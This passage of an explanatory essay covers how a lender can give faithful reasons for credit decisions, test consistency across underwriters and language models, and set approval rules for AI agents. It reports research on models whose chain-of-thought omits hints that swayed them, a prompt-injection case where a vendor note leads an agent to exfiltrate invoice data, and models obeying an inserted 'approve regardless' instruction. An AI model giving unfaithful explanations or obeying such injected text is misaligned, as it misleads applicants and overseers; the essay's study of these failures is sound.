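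The lender therefore has to report both. If the underwriter signed without reading the file, the letter shouldn't present her as having had reasons.

Human experts' explanations also often don't match how they reached their judgements (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025, *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*). The lender can't fully solve this, but its underwriters record their main reason before they see the model's score, so they can't have made the reason up to fit the model's recommendation.

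### A score that anyone can check

Faithful reasons are easiest to give when the model is simple. Suppose the lender used this score (all its figures are illustrative):

log-odds of default = −3 + 4 × debt ratio + 0.8 × missed payments − 0.1 × years in job

The debt ratio is the share of income that goes to debt payments. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of default. Log-odds of x correspond to a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

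An applicant has a debt ratio of 0.5, two missed payments and two years in her job. Her log-odds are −3 + 2 + 1.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, which is a probability of about 60%.

To say why this is high, the lender needs somebody to compare her with. A reference applicant with a debt ratio of 0.2, no missed payments and five years in the job has log-odds of −2.7, or a risk of about 6%. The gap of 3.1 splits up exactly:

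| Factor | Applicant | Reference | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 2 | 0 | 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 |
| Debt ratio | 0.5 | 0.2 | 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 |
| Years in job | 2 | 5 | 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 |

Missed payments are the main reason only when the applicant is compared with this reference. If the reference applicant had missed one payment, the contribution of missed payments would fall to 0.8 and debt would become the main reason. Both rankings are correct because they use different references. The lender should pick one reference, such as a typical approved borrower, and use it for every applicant.

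A *counterfactual* explanation tells the applicant what would have led to a different result. The 9.1% threshold corresponds to log-odds of about −2.3, so her log-odds would have to fall by 2.7.

| Change to the application | Log-odds | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 60% |
| No missed payments | −1.2 | 23% |
| No debt | −1.6 | 17% |
| No missed payments and a debt ratio of 0.22 | −2.3 | 9% |
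| No debt and ten years in the job | −2.4 | 8% |

Removing all her debt wouldn't be enough. Without the missed payments, she would also have to cut her debt ratio by more than half.

The contributions show her which facts raised her risk compared with the reference, so she knows which to check. The counterfactuals show how far she was from approval and which corrections would get her there. If the record of missed payments belongs to somebody else, she has a good reason to dispute it, although she would still have too much debt.

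If the record is right, "no missed payments" is a true explanation but useless as advice, since she can't go back and pay on time. The only other option in the table is to pay off everything and stay in her job for another eight years. If the lender counted only payments missed in the last two years, it could tell her the date hers would stop counting, which would help her more than either table.

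Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, raises a related problem with counterfactual explanations, such as telling an applicant that she would have qualified with $1,000 less debt. These explanations are supposed to describe the smallest change that would reverse the decision, but what counts as small differs between people. One applicant could repay $1,000 tomorrow, while another would find it easier to document a second income. The lender can partly address this by offering two or three alternatives. It also shouldn't promise a loan to anyone who makes the changes, because the model may have changed by the time they reapply.

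### Why one refusal can have several explanations

The contributions add up because the score only adds its factors together. They don't add up this way in most complex models, or in this one if the lender explains the probability instead of the log-odds. Adding two missed payments to the reference applicant's record raises the risk by 19 percentage points from 6%. If the lender first changes the debt and the years in the job, the same two missed payments add 37 points.

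SHAP, a widely used explanation method, deals with this by averaging each factor's effect over every order in which the factors could change. In this case, it assigns 28 points to missed payments, 21 to debt and 5 to the job, which add up to the rise from 6% to 60%. SHAP usually compares the applicant with a sample of people, called the background data, instead of one reference applicant. In a credit refusal from *The explanation dialogues* (2025), for example, the average score for "good credit" is 0.7, and the applicant's features bring it down to 0.32.

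*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) explains why SHAP can produce different reasons for the same output. For a fixed model and comparison, the exact values are unique. But calculating them means checking each factor against every combination of the others, and the number of combinations doubles with each extra factor, from four with three factors to over 500 million with 30. The software therefore samples, and a different sample of background people or combinations can change how the factors rank. Retraining the model can also change the ranking, because two equally accurate models may work differently inside.

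In one example, a model refuses a loan with high confidence. The first run of SHAP lists the credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration as the top reasons. A second run on the same model and applicant lists entirely different ones: savings, the checking account and credit history.

How often the leading reason changes between runs depends a lot on the data and the model. For one neural network and a large credit dataset, it differed in 42.9% of comparisons between runs, and an improved sampling method only reduced this to 32.0%. On two smaller datasets, the leading reason was almost always the same. These runs used 100 background people, which is a common setting. A larger sample may help but would take more computing time.

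More consistent explanations aren't necessarily more faithful. When Hwang and colleagues summarised the background people into a few clusters, the results barely changed between runs, but the top reasons often differed from those from the full data. A lender that uses SHAP should therefore record which background data it used, repeat the calculation several times and include in its letters only the reasons that keep coming up.

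### Should the lender use a simpler model instead?

Rudin thinks organisations should stop explaining black-box models in high-stakes decisions and instead use models that people can understand. An explanation of a black box is usually a second, simpler model that approximates the first. She argues that the second model can't always match the original, because if it did, the original would be unnecessary. If the two agree 90% of the time, the explanation is wrong about the original in one case out of ten.

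Even a model that accurately imitates a system may rely on different factors. COMPAS is a proprietary score that American courts use to predict whether somebody will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model of COMPAS that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may have used only factors such as age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. In that case, race would have predicted the scores fairly well, but "because you are black" would not have described how COMPAS calculated them.

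Rudin calls it a myth that black boxes are more accurate than simple models, at least for data made up of meaningful facts such as age or income. On data from one Florida county, a model with three short rules about age, sex and past offences was about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. A simple model also leaves less room for clerical mistakes. If staff mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries contain at least one error.

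Hatherley and colleagues argue that an approximate explanation can help a doctor predict how a system will behave, just as scientists learn a lot from idealised models that are strictly false. They cite a study by Wang and Yin in which explanations made people better at predicting how a model's output would change with its input. They also cite a study in which explanations helped radiologists follow an AI when it was right and overrule it when it was wrong. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) likewise argues that carefully limited approximations can give real understanding.

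These replies are fairly convincing for reviewers, who see many cases and can learn where the approximation fails. They are less convincing for letters to refused applicants, because each applicant has only one case and isn't helped by the lender's explanations being right for most other people.

But Rudin goes too far when she writes that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong". An explanation can leave things out without being false. The lender can also check a counterfactual exactly, however complicated the model is. If it tells an applicant that her estimate would have been below 9.1% with an income of 2,600, it only has to rerun the model with that income to check. The counterfactual doesn't reveal how the model works, but it is a true and useful statement about her case.

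The dispute over accuracy is easier to settle, because the lender can build both kinds of model and compare them on its own past loans. Rudin proposes that organisations be required to report how accurate interpretable models are before they introduce a black box. She also suggests a stricter rule that would ban a black box if an interpretable model does equally well. If the complex model prevented ten more defaults a month without turning away more good customers, it would save the lender 40,000, which might justify the extra work of explaining it. If the two models perform about equally well, the lender has little reason to use one it can't interpret.

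### Can a language model explain itself?

A lender may want a language model to read bank statements and applicants' letters, which three rules can't do. Many language models write out their reasoning (a *chain of thought*) before they answer, so they seem to explain themselves. Barez and colleagues estimate that about 22% of 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought relied on this text as an account of how the model works.

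A model's explanation of how it reached an answer can be wrong even for very simple tasks. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The model partly used a memorised shortcut for adding numbers of roughly that size. When the researchers asked how it had found the answer, its reply described the school method of carrying the one.

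To test whether a model's chain of thought is faithful, researchers often ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the change, so a faithful chain of thought should mention it. Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic ran such experiments in 2025. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that, in these experiments, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time when it had followed it, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

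Young repeated the test with 12 openly available reasoning models and found higher rates of acknowledging the hints, from 39.7% to 89.9%. DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8%, almost double its earlier result. Young's hints were more explicit and the standard for acknowledging them was looser, so the increase doesn't mean the model had become more honest. A different way of judging the same answers raised the average for all the models from 69.7% to 82.6%. The exact percentages are therefore not very informative on their own, but every model left out the hint in a good share of cases.

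Two of Young's other findings matter for a lender:

- The models were least open about hints that they had given the same answer before, which they mentioned 35.5% of the time. A note in the file that the lender refused this applicant last year might have a similar effect.
- Keyword searches found the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. If the lender copies the final answer into its letter, the applicant may not see a factor that the model had openly discussed a moment earlier.

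Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that hint tests confuse unfaithful explanations with incomplete ones, since no short text can mention everything that influenced an answer. They had models, most of them small, answer the same question many times. In some settings, the chance that at least one chain of thought mentioned the hint rose to 90%, but for other kinds of hint, extra attempts hardly helped. The distinction between unfaithful and incomplete explanations is useful to researchers but matters less to a loan applicant. If the lender's letter leaves out the fact that decided her case, it misleads her even if the rest is accurate.

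Newer models give more grounds for optimism. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on tasks such as predicting heart disease from a patient's details. Other AI models, acting as observers, predicted each model's answer to a slightly different case, with and without seeing the explanation of its original answer.

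The explanations removed between 11% and 37% of the observers' errors. For instance, if an observer is right 80% of the time without explanations and 86% with them, the explanations have removed 30% of the errors. The models' own explanations helped more than explanations other models wrote for the same answers, which suggests that they contain some self-knowledge. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested human observers as well and, according to Mayne and colleagues, also found positive results.

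But between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled every observer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It let the car go straight, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved into the men.

Current models may do better than these. But even if only 5% of explanations were seriously misleading, a lender that sent 1,960 refusal letters a month would mislead about 98 people each month. It therefore shouldn't use a language model's stated reasons in those letters without testing them.

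### Change one fact and compare

The lender can run such a test without access to the model's internals. It takes past files, makes two versions of each that differ in one fact, and checks whether the decision and the stated reason change together.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated this procedure and applied it to seven language models, using 2,500 synthetic loan applications. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often than otherwise identical applicants from a majority religion. When the decision differed between the two versions of an application, the model cited religion only 12.4% of the time. In one pair, it called the same debt too high for one version of the applicant and acceptable for the other. Two Gemma models favored applications written in a formal tone by 3.3 and 4.4 points, also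 mostly without mentioning tone.

For the lender, the test could go like this:

1. Choose some facts that should matter, such as missed payments, and some that shouldn't, such as the tone of a letter.
2. Write two versions of each file and check that nothing else differs.
3. Run both versions and count the decisions that change in each direction.
4. Read the stated reasons in the pairs where the decision changed, and count how many cite the fact.

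Suppose the lender tests a formal and an informal version of 1,000 files. The model approves 60 applicants only in the formal version and 20 only in the informal one. If tone made no difference, random variation between runs would split these 80 pairs about evenly, and a 60 to 20 split would be very unlikely. So the formal tone raises the approval rate by about 4 percentage points. If the model's stated reasons mention tone in only 8 of the 80 pairs, they usually omit a factor that affects its decisions.

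For facts that should matter, the lender has to look at the estimate as well as the decision. The applicant with a 60% risk would still be refused if she had no debt, because her risk would only fall to 17%. Someone who looked only at the decision would wrongly conclude that debt wasn't a reason. If the system gives no estimate, the lender can change debt and missed payments together, or test files closer to the threshold.

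The test detects only the factors that somebody thought to vary. Changing one fact can accidentally change another, for instance if the informal letter is also shorter. An effect isn't always unfair, as there may be a legitimate reason for it that the model's explanation leaves out. Underwriters can take the test too, as long as each sees only one version, since anyone who saw both would notice the difference.

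If the stated reasons fail, the lender can still use the language model to extract the applicant's income, debts and missed payments from documents. An underwriter would check these against the originals, and the lender would calculate the transparent score from them. Young describes a similar approach, in which a language model translates a question into code that produces the answer. This doesn't work for judgements that nobody can turn into a formula, such as whether a business plan is realistic. The underwriter would have to make those herself and give her own reasons.

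## Check that like cases are decided alike

The lender could give every applicant true reasons and still treat two people with the same finances differently. One file may have gone to a stricter underwriter, or a language model might have recommended approval if the lender had run it a second time. Neither applicant could tell this from her own letter, so the lender has to compare decisions with each other. It can do so at four levels:

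| Level | What the lender compares |
|---|---|
| Same case again | Two runs of a model, or two readings by one underwriter months apart, on an identical file |
| Similar cases | Two files with the same relevant facts but different wording, order or layout |
| Different reviewers | Two underwriters, or two models, on the same file |
| Before and after an update | The old and new versions of a model on the same file |

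*A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility* of language models defines repeatability as agreement under identical conditions and reproducibility as agreement under specified different conditions.

Consistent decisions can still be wrong. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), a small language model labelled 30 items in contracts twelve times each, under four versions of the request. It gave the same label all twelve times for 20 items, but four of those labels were wrong. Inconsistency does reveal errors, because if two answers to the same yes/no question differ, one of them must be wrong.

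Consistency is also different from fairness between groups. A lender that marked down everyone from one district would be consistent but unfair. A lender that tossed a coin for each applicant would treat groups equally on average but like cases differently. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, mention a Virginia judge who settled a child custody case with a coin toss. The state's supreme court permanently removed him.

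### How much underwriters disagree

People are the right baseline, because the lender would otherwise rely on them. *Noise* (2021), by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, defines noise as unwanted variation in judgments of the same case. Bias is the average error, so a team can be unbiased and still very noisy.

Two of the three ran a *noise audit* at an insurance company, in which specialists independently priced the same realistic cases. In Conversable Economist's *Bias Has Been Overestimated at the Expense of Noise* (2019), Kahneman explains that the measure is the difference between two randomly chosen underwriters' premiums, divided by the average of the two. If one sets a premium of 8,000 and the other 14,000, the difference is 6,000, or 55% of the average.

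The median difference was 55%, according to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company*. For claims adjusters, who decide how much to pay out, it was 43%. When the three researchers asked 828 senior executives in various industries how much variation they expected in expert judgments, the median answer was 10%.

These figures come from one insurer, and prices can vary more than yes/no decisions, so the lender shouldn't expect 55% of its decisions to differ. It can run its own audit. In Kahneman's protocol, as NBC New York describes it, at least 12 experts judge two or three realistic cases without talking to each other. The executives say beforehand how much disagreement they expect and would accept. A few cases are enough to show a large spread in prices, but yes/no decisions carry less information, so the lender needs many more files.

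### Measuring agreement

Suppose two of the lender's underwriters independently judge the same 100 files, chosen from both sides of the threshold. The figures are illustrative.

| | Second underwriter approves | Second underwriter declines |
|---|---|---|
| First underwriter approves | 60 | 9 |
| First underwriter declines | 9 | 22 |

They agree on 82 files, so raw agreement is 82%. For the other 18 applicants, the result depends on who opens the file.

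But two underwriters who approved at random would also agree quite often. Each of these two approves 69% of the files. If their decisions had nothing to do with the files, both would approve 0.69 × 0.69 = 47.6% of them and both would decline 0.31 × 0.31 = 9.6%, for an expected agreement of 57.2%. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this by asking how much of the remaining agreement they achieved:

kappa = (0.82 − 0.572) / (1 − 0.572) ≈ 0.58

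Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On the scale used in *Performance of deepseek-R1 and ChatGPT-5.4 thinking*, a kappa of 0.58 is "moderate". With only 100 files, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.40 to 0.75.

The correction matters most when one answer is much more common than the other. If both underwriters had approved 82 files, and each had declined nine that the other approved, raw agreement would still be 82%. But kappa would be about −0.10, because they would never have declined the same file.

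For the same reason, kappa can make a fairly stable system look poor. In *Accuracy and reliability of Manus, ChatGPT, and Claude in case-based dental diagnosis*, Claude was right both times or wrong both times on 112 of 117 cases (96%). Its kappa was only 0.71 because it was right on nearly all the cases, which made chance agreement high. The lender should keep the full table with the kappa and avoid comparing kappas between queues with very different approval rates.

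### What language models do with the same case

A formula such as the lender's simple score always returns the same output for the same input, but language models often don't. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme took 500 cases from US federal appeals courts in which one judge had dissented, and asked three models 20 times per case which party should win. They set the *temperature*, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero. Claude 3.5 still changed its answer at least once on 10.6% of the cases, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. Possible causes include differences between servers and in the order in which they add numbers.

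A legal expert who reviewed pairs of contradictory answers from the model found no unsound analysis in any of them. The answers differed only in the weight given to each argument. A refused applicant could therefore get a sensible explanation for a result that a second run would have reversed.

These rates sound worse than they are, because 20 runs give a model many chances to change its answer. A model that gives its less common answer 5% of the time has a 64% chance of giving it at least once in 20 runs, but two runs will differ only 9.5% of the time. The cases were also hard enough to divide judges, and the models are old.

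More recent models did better when researchers twice asked them the same 150 patient questions about respiratory problems. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports that the two answers were clinically consistent for 94.0% of questions with ChatGPT-5.5, 89.3% with Gemini 3.5 Flash and 84.7% with Grok 4.1. The answers had major inconsistencies about how urgently the patient needed care in 1.3% to 5.3% of pairs. *Large language models for late-life depression*, a smaller study, found a range of 3.3% to 13.3%, which is only one to four of the 30 pairs for each model.

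When a model decides the same cases repeatedly, the verdicts that change tend to be the close ones. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a model estimated the probability that an answer met a written criterion. Over five passes through one dataset, 2.9% of its verdicts changed at least once, and each of these had an average probability between 40% and 60%.

Small inconsistencies may also add up when a system ranks people. In *Street-Level AI*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025) had two small models rank households in St. Louis by their need for housing support, based on real questionnaires. The correlation between two rankings by the same model was only 0.03 to 0.48, where 1 would mean an identical order. For each ranking, the model compared a random 40% of the possible pairs of households, so some of the difference may come from which pairs it compared.

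#### Wording, order and hardship stories

Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, wrote résumés for 102 invented candidates and presented the same facts in different ways, for instance in paragraphs instead of bullet points or in more polished prose. Six small open models scored each résumé separately. The new presentation changed which of two candidates came out ahead in 28.5% to 45.6% of comparisons, depending on the model and prompt format. The system that was best at recognising the stronger candidate still reversed 29.6% of comparisons. Some pairs were equally qualified, so even a tiny change in score could count as a reversal. A reversal can also correct a mistake.

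By contrast, *The Paradox of Robustness* (Chun and Elkins, 2026) found that emotional stories made almost no difference to decisions with explicit rules. In one case, an applicant for a mortgage refinance had a credit score of 672, below the required 680. Some versions of the file added a vivid account of hardship, and others added a neutral passage of similar length. Across loans, medical triage and grade appeals, eight models decided the two versions differently in 2.9% of 6,734 pairs, about equally in both directions.

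The most likely reason for the gap is that scoring a résumé requires judgment, whereas applying a threshold of 680 does not. Both studies tested small Llama and Mistral models, so model size probably isn't the whole explanation. But clear rules didn't make the models safe from manipulation. When the researchers inserted an instruction to approve regardless, seven of the eight models complied. An applicant could try putting such an instruction in a cover letter.

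Evidence is mixed on whether the order of information affects decisions. In *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency in Neurodevelopmental Disorders*, Wodziński, Wodzińska and colleagues (2026) gave disability-benefit cases to 35 experts and seven models. Putting the negative information first didn't significantly change either group's decisions. But both groups showed a different kind of inconsistency, because their ratings of how well a person functioned weren't significantly associated with whether they granted support.

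Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 hiring, lending and triage requests to five current models. In rankings of four candidates, being listed first improved a candidate's rank by an average of 0.11 places. This effect is small, but at least about as large as any difference they measured between racial groups, none of which remained significant after statistical correction. Rewording the instructions didn't measurably change the gap between groups. Individual decisions may still have changed, since changes in opposite directions cancel out in an average.

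### A test to repeat at every update

Suppose the lender wants a language model to read whole files and recommend a decision. It could build on the earlier test with pairs of files that differ in one fact:

1. Choose a fixed set of 300 files, with extra ones near the threshold, and record the right answer wherever experienced underwriters agree on one.
2. Run every file ten times without changes, using the same settings as in normal operation.
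3. Change details that shouldn't matter, such as the wording, the layout or the order of the documents.
4. Change facts that should matter by enough to reverse the decision.
5. Repeat all of this whenever the model, its instructions or the surrounding software changes.

The unchanged runs provide the baseline. If two of them differ on 4% of files and a reworded file gets a different decision 10% of the time, the rewording accounts for about 6 of those 10 percentage points.

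A model that refused everybody would pass the third step, so the lender also needs the fourth. Kunievsky and Evans (2025) define both requirements formally in *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*. Requests should produce the same distribution of answers if they have the same meaning, and different distributions if they don't. They split the variation in a model's answers into a share due to meaning, a share due to wording and a remainder. For the lender, most of the variation should come from differences between applicants' circumstances. In the experiment by Chun and Elkins, models responded correctly to changed evidence 82.2% of the time, and most failures occurred in two grade appeals that depended on ambiguous documentation.

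The lender should send each version of a file in a separate request. When Vohra and Ravikiran put identical applications side by side under different names, the models always ranked them equally and, when asked, usually described the request as a test of fairness or bias. A side-by-side test would therefore reveal little about how the models treat applicants one at a time.

Average accuracy is a poor guide to whether an update is safe. Suppose the old version gets 180 of 200 files right and the new one 186. The new version may have corrected 14 mistakes and made eight new ones. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, call these eight *negative flips* and divide them by the 180 files the old version got right, for a rate of 4.4%. They studied five updates of small open models on a set of programming problems. The old versions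 solved between 43 and 125 of the problems analysed, and the new versions got 10 to 17 of those wrong. No single warning sign reliably predicted which answers would go wrong, so the lender has to rerun its files.

*Prompt Migration* (2025) describes how the software company Tursio handles model updates. Tursio runs a fixed set of tests on the new model, rewrites the instructions for tasks that fail, and repeats this until everything passes. Then it checks the current workload. The first update took a couple of months, and later ones about two weeks. The new instructions may fit only the test files, so the lender should set aside about 100 of its 300 files until the end.

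### Remedies and what they cost

*Written criteria* tell reviewers what to look for. Kahneman advises assessing different attributes separately, UBS reports, so an underwriter might rate income stability, affordability and payment history before giving an overall view. Experienced staff need time to write the criteria, and no list covers everything. Criteria also don't guarantee consistency. In *Test-Retest Reliability of Large Language Models and Their Concordance With Human Experts*, models applied a scoring guide to clinical summaries five times. Agreement between the runs, measured by a version of kappa for repeated ratings, ranged from 0.32 to 1.00, depending on the model and instructions.

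*Fixed model versions* prevent unannounced changes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* requested the "latest" version of a model and didn't record which version answered in its main runs. A lender that did the same couldn't reconstruct its own decisions. Fixing the version delays access to improvements, and providers eventually withdraw old versions. Answers can also still vary between runs of the same version.

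*Combining several runs* reduces that variation. If a model recommends approval for a file in 80% of runs, a single run gives the other answer 20% of the time, but a majority of five runs does so only about 6% of the time. Five runs cost five times as much as one. Combining runs does not correct an error the model makes every time. It also helps little when the model is evenly split on a file, and such a file should go to an underwriter.

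*Second readers* are the most expensive remedy. At the earlier rate of 40 per review, a second reading of all 2,000 recommended declines would cost 80,000 a month. If the two underwriters disagreed on 18% of them, having a third settle each dispute would add 14,400. Limiting second readings to files near the threshold would cost much less. A different model could also flag files for a second look, but it might flag many of them. In *AutoScreen-FW* (2026), three language models gave different final judgments on 39% of résumés.

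### Doesn't justice need discretion?

Some people will object that all this testing would discourage the exceptions a good decision-maker makes. Pokharel and colleagues give the objection some support. Homelessness caseworkers are what the political scientist Michael Lipsky called *street-level bureaucrats*, public employees who use their experience to decide how a policy applies to each person. Earlier research by members of the same team found that caseworkers sometimes favoured less vulnerable households, but that their discretion brought larger gains when they provided more intensive services. Strictly following a vulnerability score might have made these decisions more uniform but less useful.

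Treating like cases alike still leaves room for unusual facts. An applicant whose income has dipped only because her café closes every winter is in a different position from one whose income is falling for good. An exception for her is consistent as long as another underwriter who noticed the same fact would treat it the same way. Kahneman objected that a customer's premium depended on which underwriter handled it, and an exception based on the customer's circumstances doesn't have that problem.

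The lender should therefore let underwriters depart from the written criteria, as long as they record each departure and the fact that justified it on the form where they already give their reasons. It can show some of these files to a second underwriter without the recorded reason, and check whether the resulting loans are repaid. If the same good reason keeps coming up, the lender should add it to the criteria.

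This has limits because experienced people can't always put their judgement into words, and the records leave out applicants who deserved the same exception and didn't get it. When the lender accepts a reason such as the café's winter closure, it should search its recent refusals for other seasonal businesses and look at those files again.

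## Set approval rules for AI agents that take many actions

The lender's model makes one recommendation per applicant, and an underwriter can check it by reading one file. An *agent* is an AI system that plans and carries out many steps using tools such as email or a database. Suppose the lender has an agent prepare its loan files. It opens documents, copies figures into a summary, writes to applicants for missing papers and updates their records. It makes 400 requests for approval in an eight-hour day, which leaves a single reviewer 72 seconds for each. (The lender's figures are again illustrative.)

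Another problem is that a consequential decision may be spread over steps that each look harmless. For example, an agent that can't find an applicant's second payslip might email her at an address she no longer uses, mark her application "incomplete" a week later, and close it the week after under a rule for abandoned applications. A reviewer could reasonably approve each step, but together they amount to a refusal without any underwriter having read the file.

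*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case. A user tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals of some invoices. Malicious instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice data into a file. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and file name look fine, so the reviewer can see the problem only if she knows what went into the file several steps earlier.

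### How often people approve, and what they miss

Most of the public data comes from coding agents, which write and run software. When Anthropic published *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) in March, its coding agent by default asked users to approve every file change and shell command (a typed instruction to the computer). The figures below come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

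| Published | What Anthropic counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Sessions that ran without any manual approval | About 20% for users with fewer than 50 sessions, over 40% by 750 sessions |
| February 2026 | Turns that the user interrupted | 5% for users with around 10 sessions, about 9% for more experienced ones |
| August 2026 | Permission requests that users approved | 97% |
| August 2026 | Proposed plans that users rejected | 39% |
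| August 2026 | Interactive sessions that started with permission checks switched off | 25% |

The 97% approval rate is as ambiguous as the lender's 2% override rate. Most commands are probably harmless, so even a careful user would approve most of them.

Anthropic also reports a more informative experiment, in which it hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

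Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people, and those who got through 50 requests may have been quicker to click from the start. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, where a deleted file would have mattered to them. Anthropic was also making the case for its own product, in which software, rather than the user, reviews the requests. That software blocked 89% of the same commands. The software developer Simon Willison agrees that constant requests don't make people behave safely, but points out that the other 11% would still get through.

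Even so, having one person answer 400 requests a day would be hard to defend. At 72 seconds each, the lender's reviewer would reach her fiftieth request after an hour.

### Do agents push people out of the loop?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising agents makes people worse at supervising them. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

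1. The user has two jobs at once, because she wants the agent to finish her task and also has to judge whether each step is safe.
2. The agent produces more material than she can follow, so she stops paying close attention to what she approves. This is known as *approval fatigue*.
3. Since the agent does the work, she gets less practice and becomes less able to spot mistakes. Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983.
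4. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train on them, later agents may learn to write confident, simplified plans that are easy to approve.

The paper reviews other people's research without running its own experiment. Anthropic's test supports the second step fairly well. The third step is plausible, but some of the evidence is self-reports and an early study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with language models, which is weak evidence about supervising agents. The fourth step is a hypothesis, and Mitchell and colleagues call the feedback loop "potential".

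Mitchell and colleagues argue that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions, which the user has to authorise while keeping track of a long plan. They are responding to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines.

Anthropic's February data gives the objection some support. Experienced users approve fewer individual steps but interrupt more often, which Anthropic interprets as a shift towards watching the agent and stepping in when necessary. However, users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or corrections (32%) or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%), so the higher rate doesn't show that experienced users catch more dangerous actions. The lender also can't take back an email it has sent, whereas programmers can test code before they release it.

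The two sides disagree less about what to do. Anthropic argues against requiring a person to approve every action, since this adds friction without necessarily making anything safer. Mitchell and colleagues don't propose such a rule either. They want organisations to specify what an agent may do without approval, let people review related actions in batches, require explicit checks before consequential steps, and assign oversight to someone who doesn't benefit from approving.

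### Sort the actions, then choose a rule for each

The lender should first list everything the agent's tools allow, including actions it doesn't expect the agent to take. It can then ask three questions about each action:

- *Reversibility:* Can the lender undo it completely, and until when?
- *Reach:* How many people or records does it affect, and does anything leave the lender's own systems?
- *Effect on a person:* Could it change whether somebody gets a loan, or expose private information?

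Published schemes are often simpler. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has three tiers: routine actions run and are logged, medium-risk actions also trigger a notification, and irreversible or costly ones wait for approval. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) sorts actions by reversibility and impact, and adds a category that the software always blocks. The lender has good reason to consider the effect on a person separately. It can reopen a closed application with a click, but the applicant may by then have lost the house she wanted to buy.

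There are four rules to choose from:

- *Prior approval* makes the action wait for a person. It suits actions that are hard to undo or that count against an applicant.
- *A delay with a veto* lets the action go ahead after a set time unless a person stops it. It suits actions where a mistake would be only a nuisance.
- *A log with sampling* lets the action run at once, and a person checks some of the records later.
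- *Prohibition* blocks the action altogether.

For the lender, the result might look like this:

| Action | Requests per day | Reason | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a document, copy a figure into a draft summary, draft an email | 360 | The lender can correct mistakes before anyone relies on them | Log with sampling |
| Send a standard reminder about missing papers | 15 | The lender can't take it back, but it does little harm | Two-hour delay with a veto |
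| Send an applicant an email that the agent wrote itself | 17 | The lender can't take it back, and it may mislead her | Prior approval |
| Close an application as incomplete | 8 | It amounts to a refusal | Prior approval |
| Send applicants' data to outsiders, change where a loan is paid, edit its own permissions | 0 | The harm could be severe and permanent | Prohibition |

The reviewer now has 40 requests a day instead of 400, so she can spend 12 minutes on each if somebody else checks the sample of logged actions. If she checks 36 of the 360 logged actions herself, at two minutes each, that takes 72 minutes and leaves about ten minutes per request. Either way, she has too little time for a credit decision, which gets at least 24 minutes under the lender's new review, so she should pass any such decision to an underwriter.

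Sampling is better at finding repeated mistakes than single ones. A 10% sample of an agent's actions has a 10% chance of including one particular error. If the agent makes the same mistake ten times a day, the sample has about a 65% chance of including at least one instance on the first day and about a 96% chance within three days.

Some actions can be reversed only for a limited time. Suppose the agent reads an income of 2,900 on a payslip and records it as 1,900. Anyone can correct the figure before an underwriter relies on it, but afterwards the lender may already have sent a refusal. The underwriter should therefore see the payslip next to the figure, no matter how many log entries someone samples later.

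Most organisations could probably log a large share of an agent's actions instead of requiring approval for each one. In its February data, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of actions through its public programming interface appeared irreversible. But Anthropic's own model classified the actions, and nearly half of them were in software engineering.

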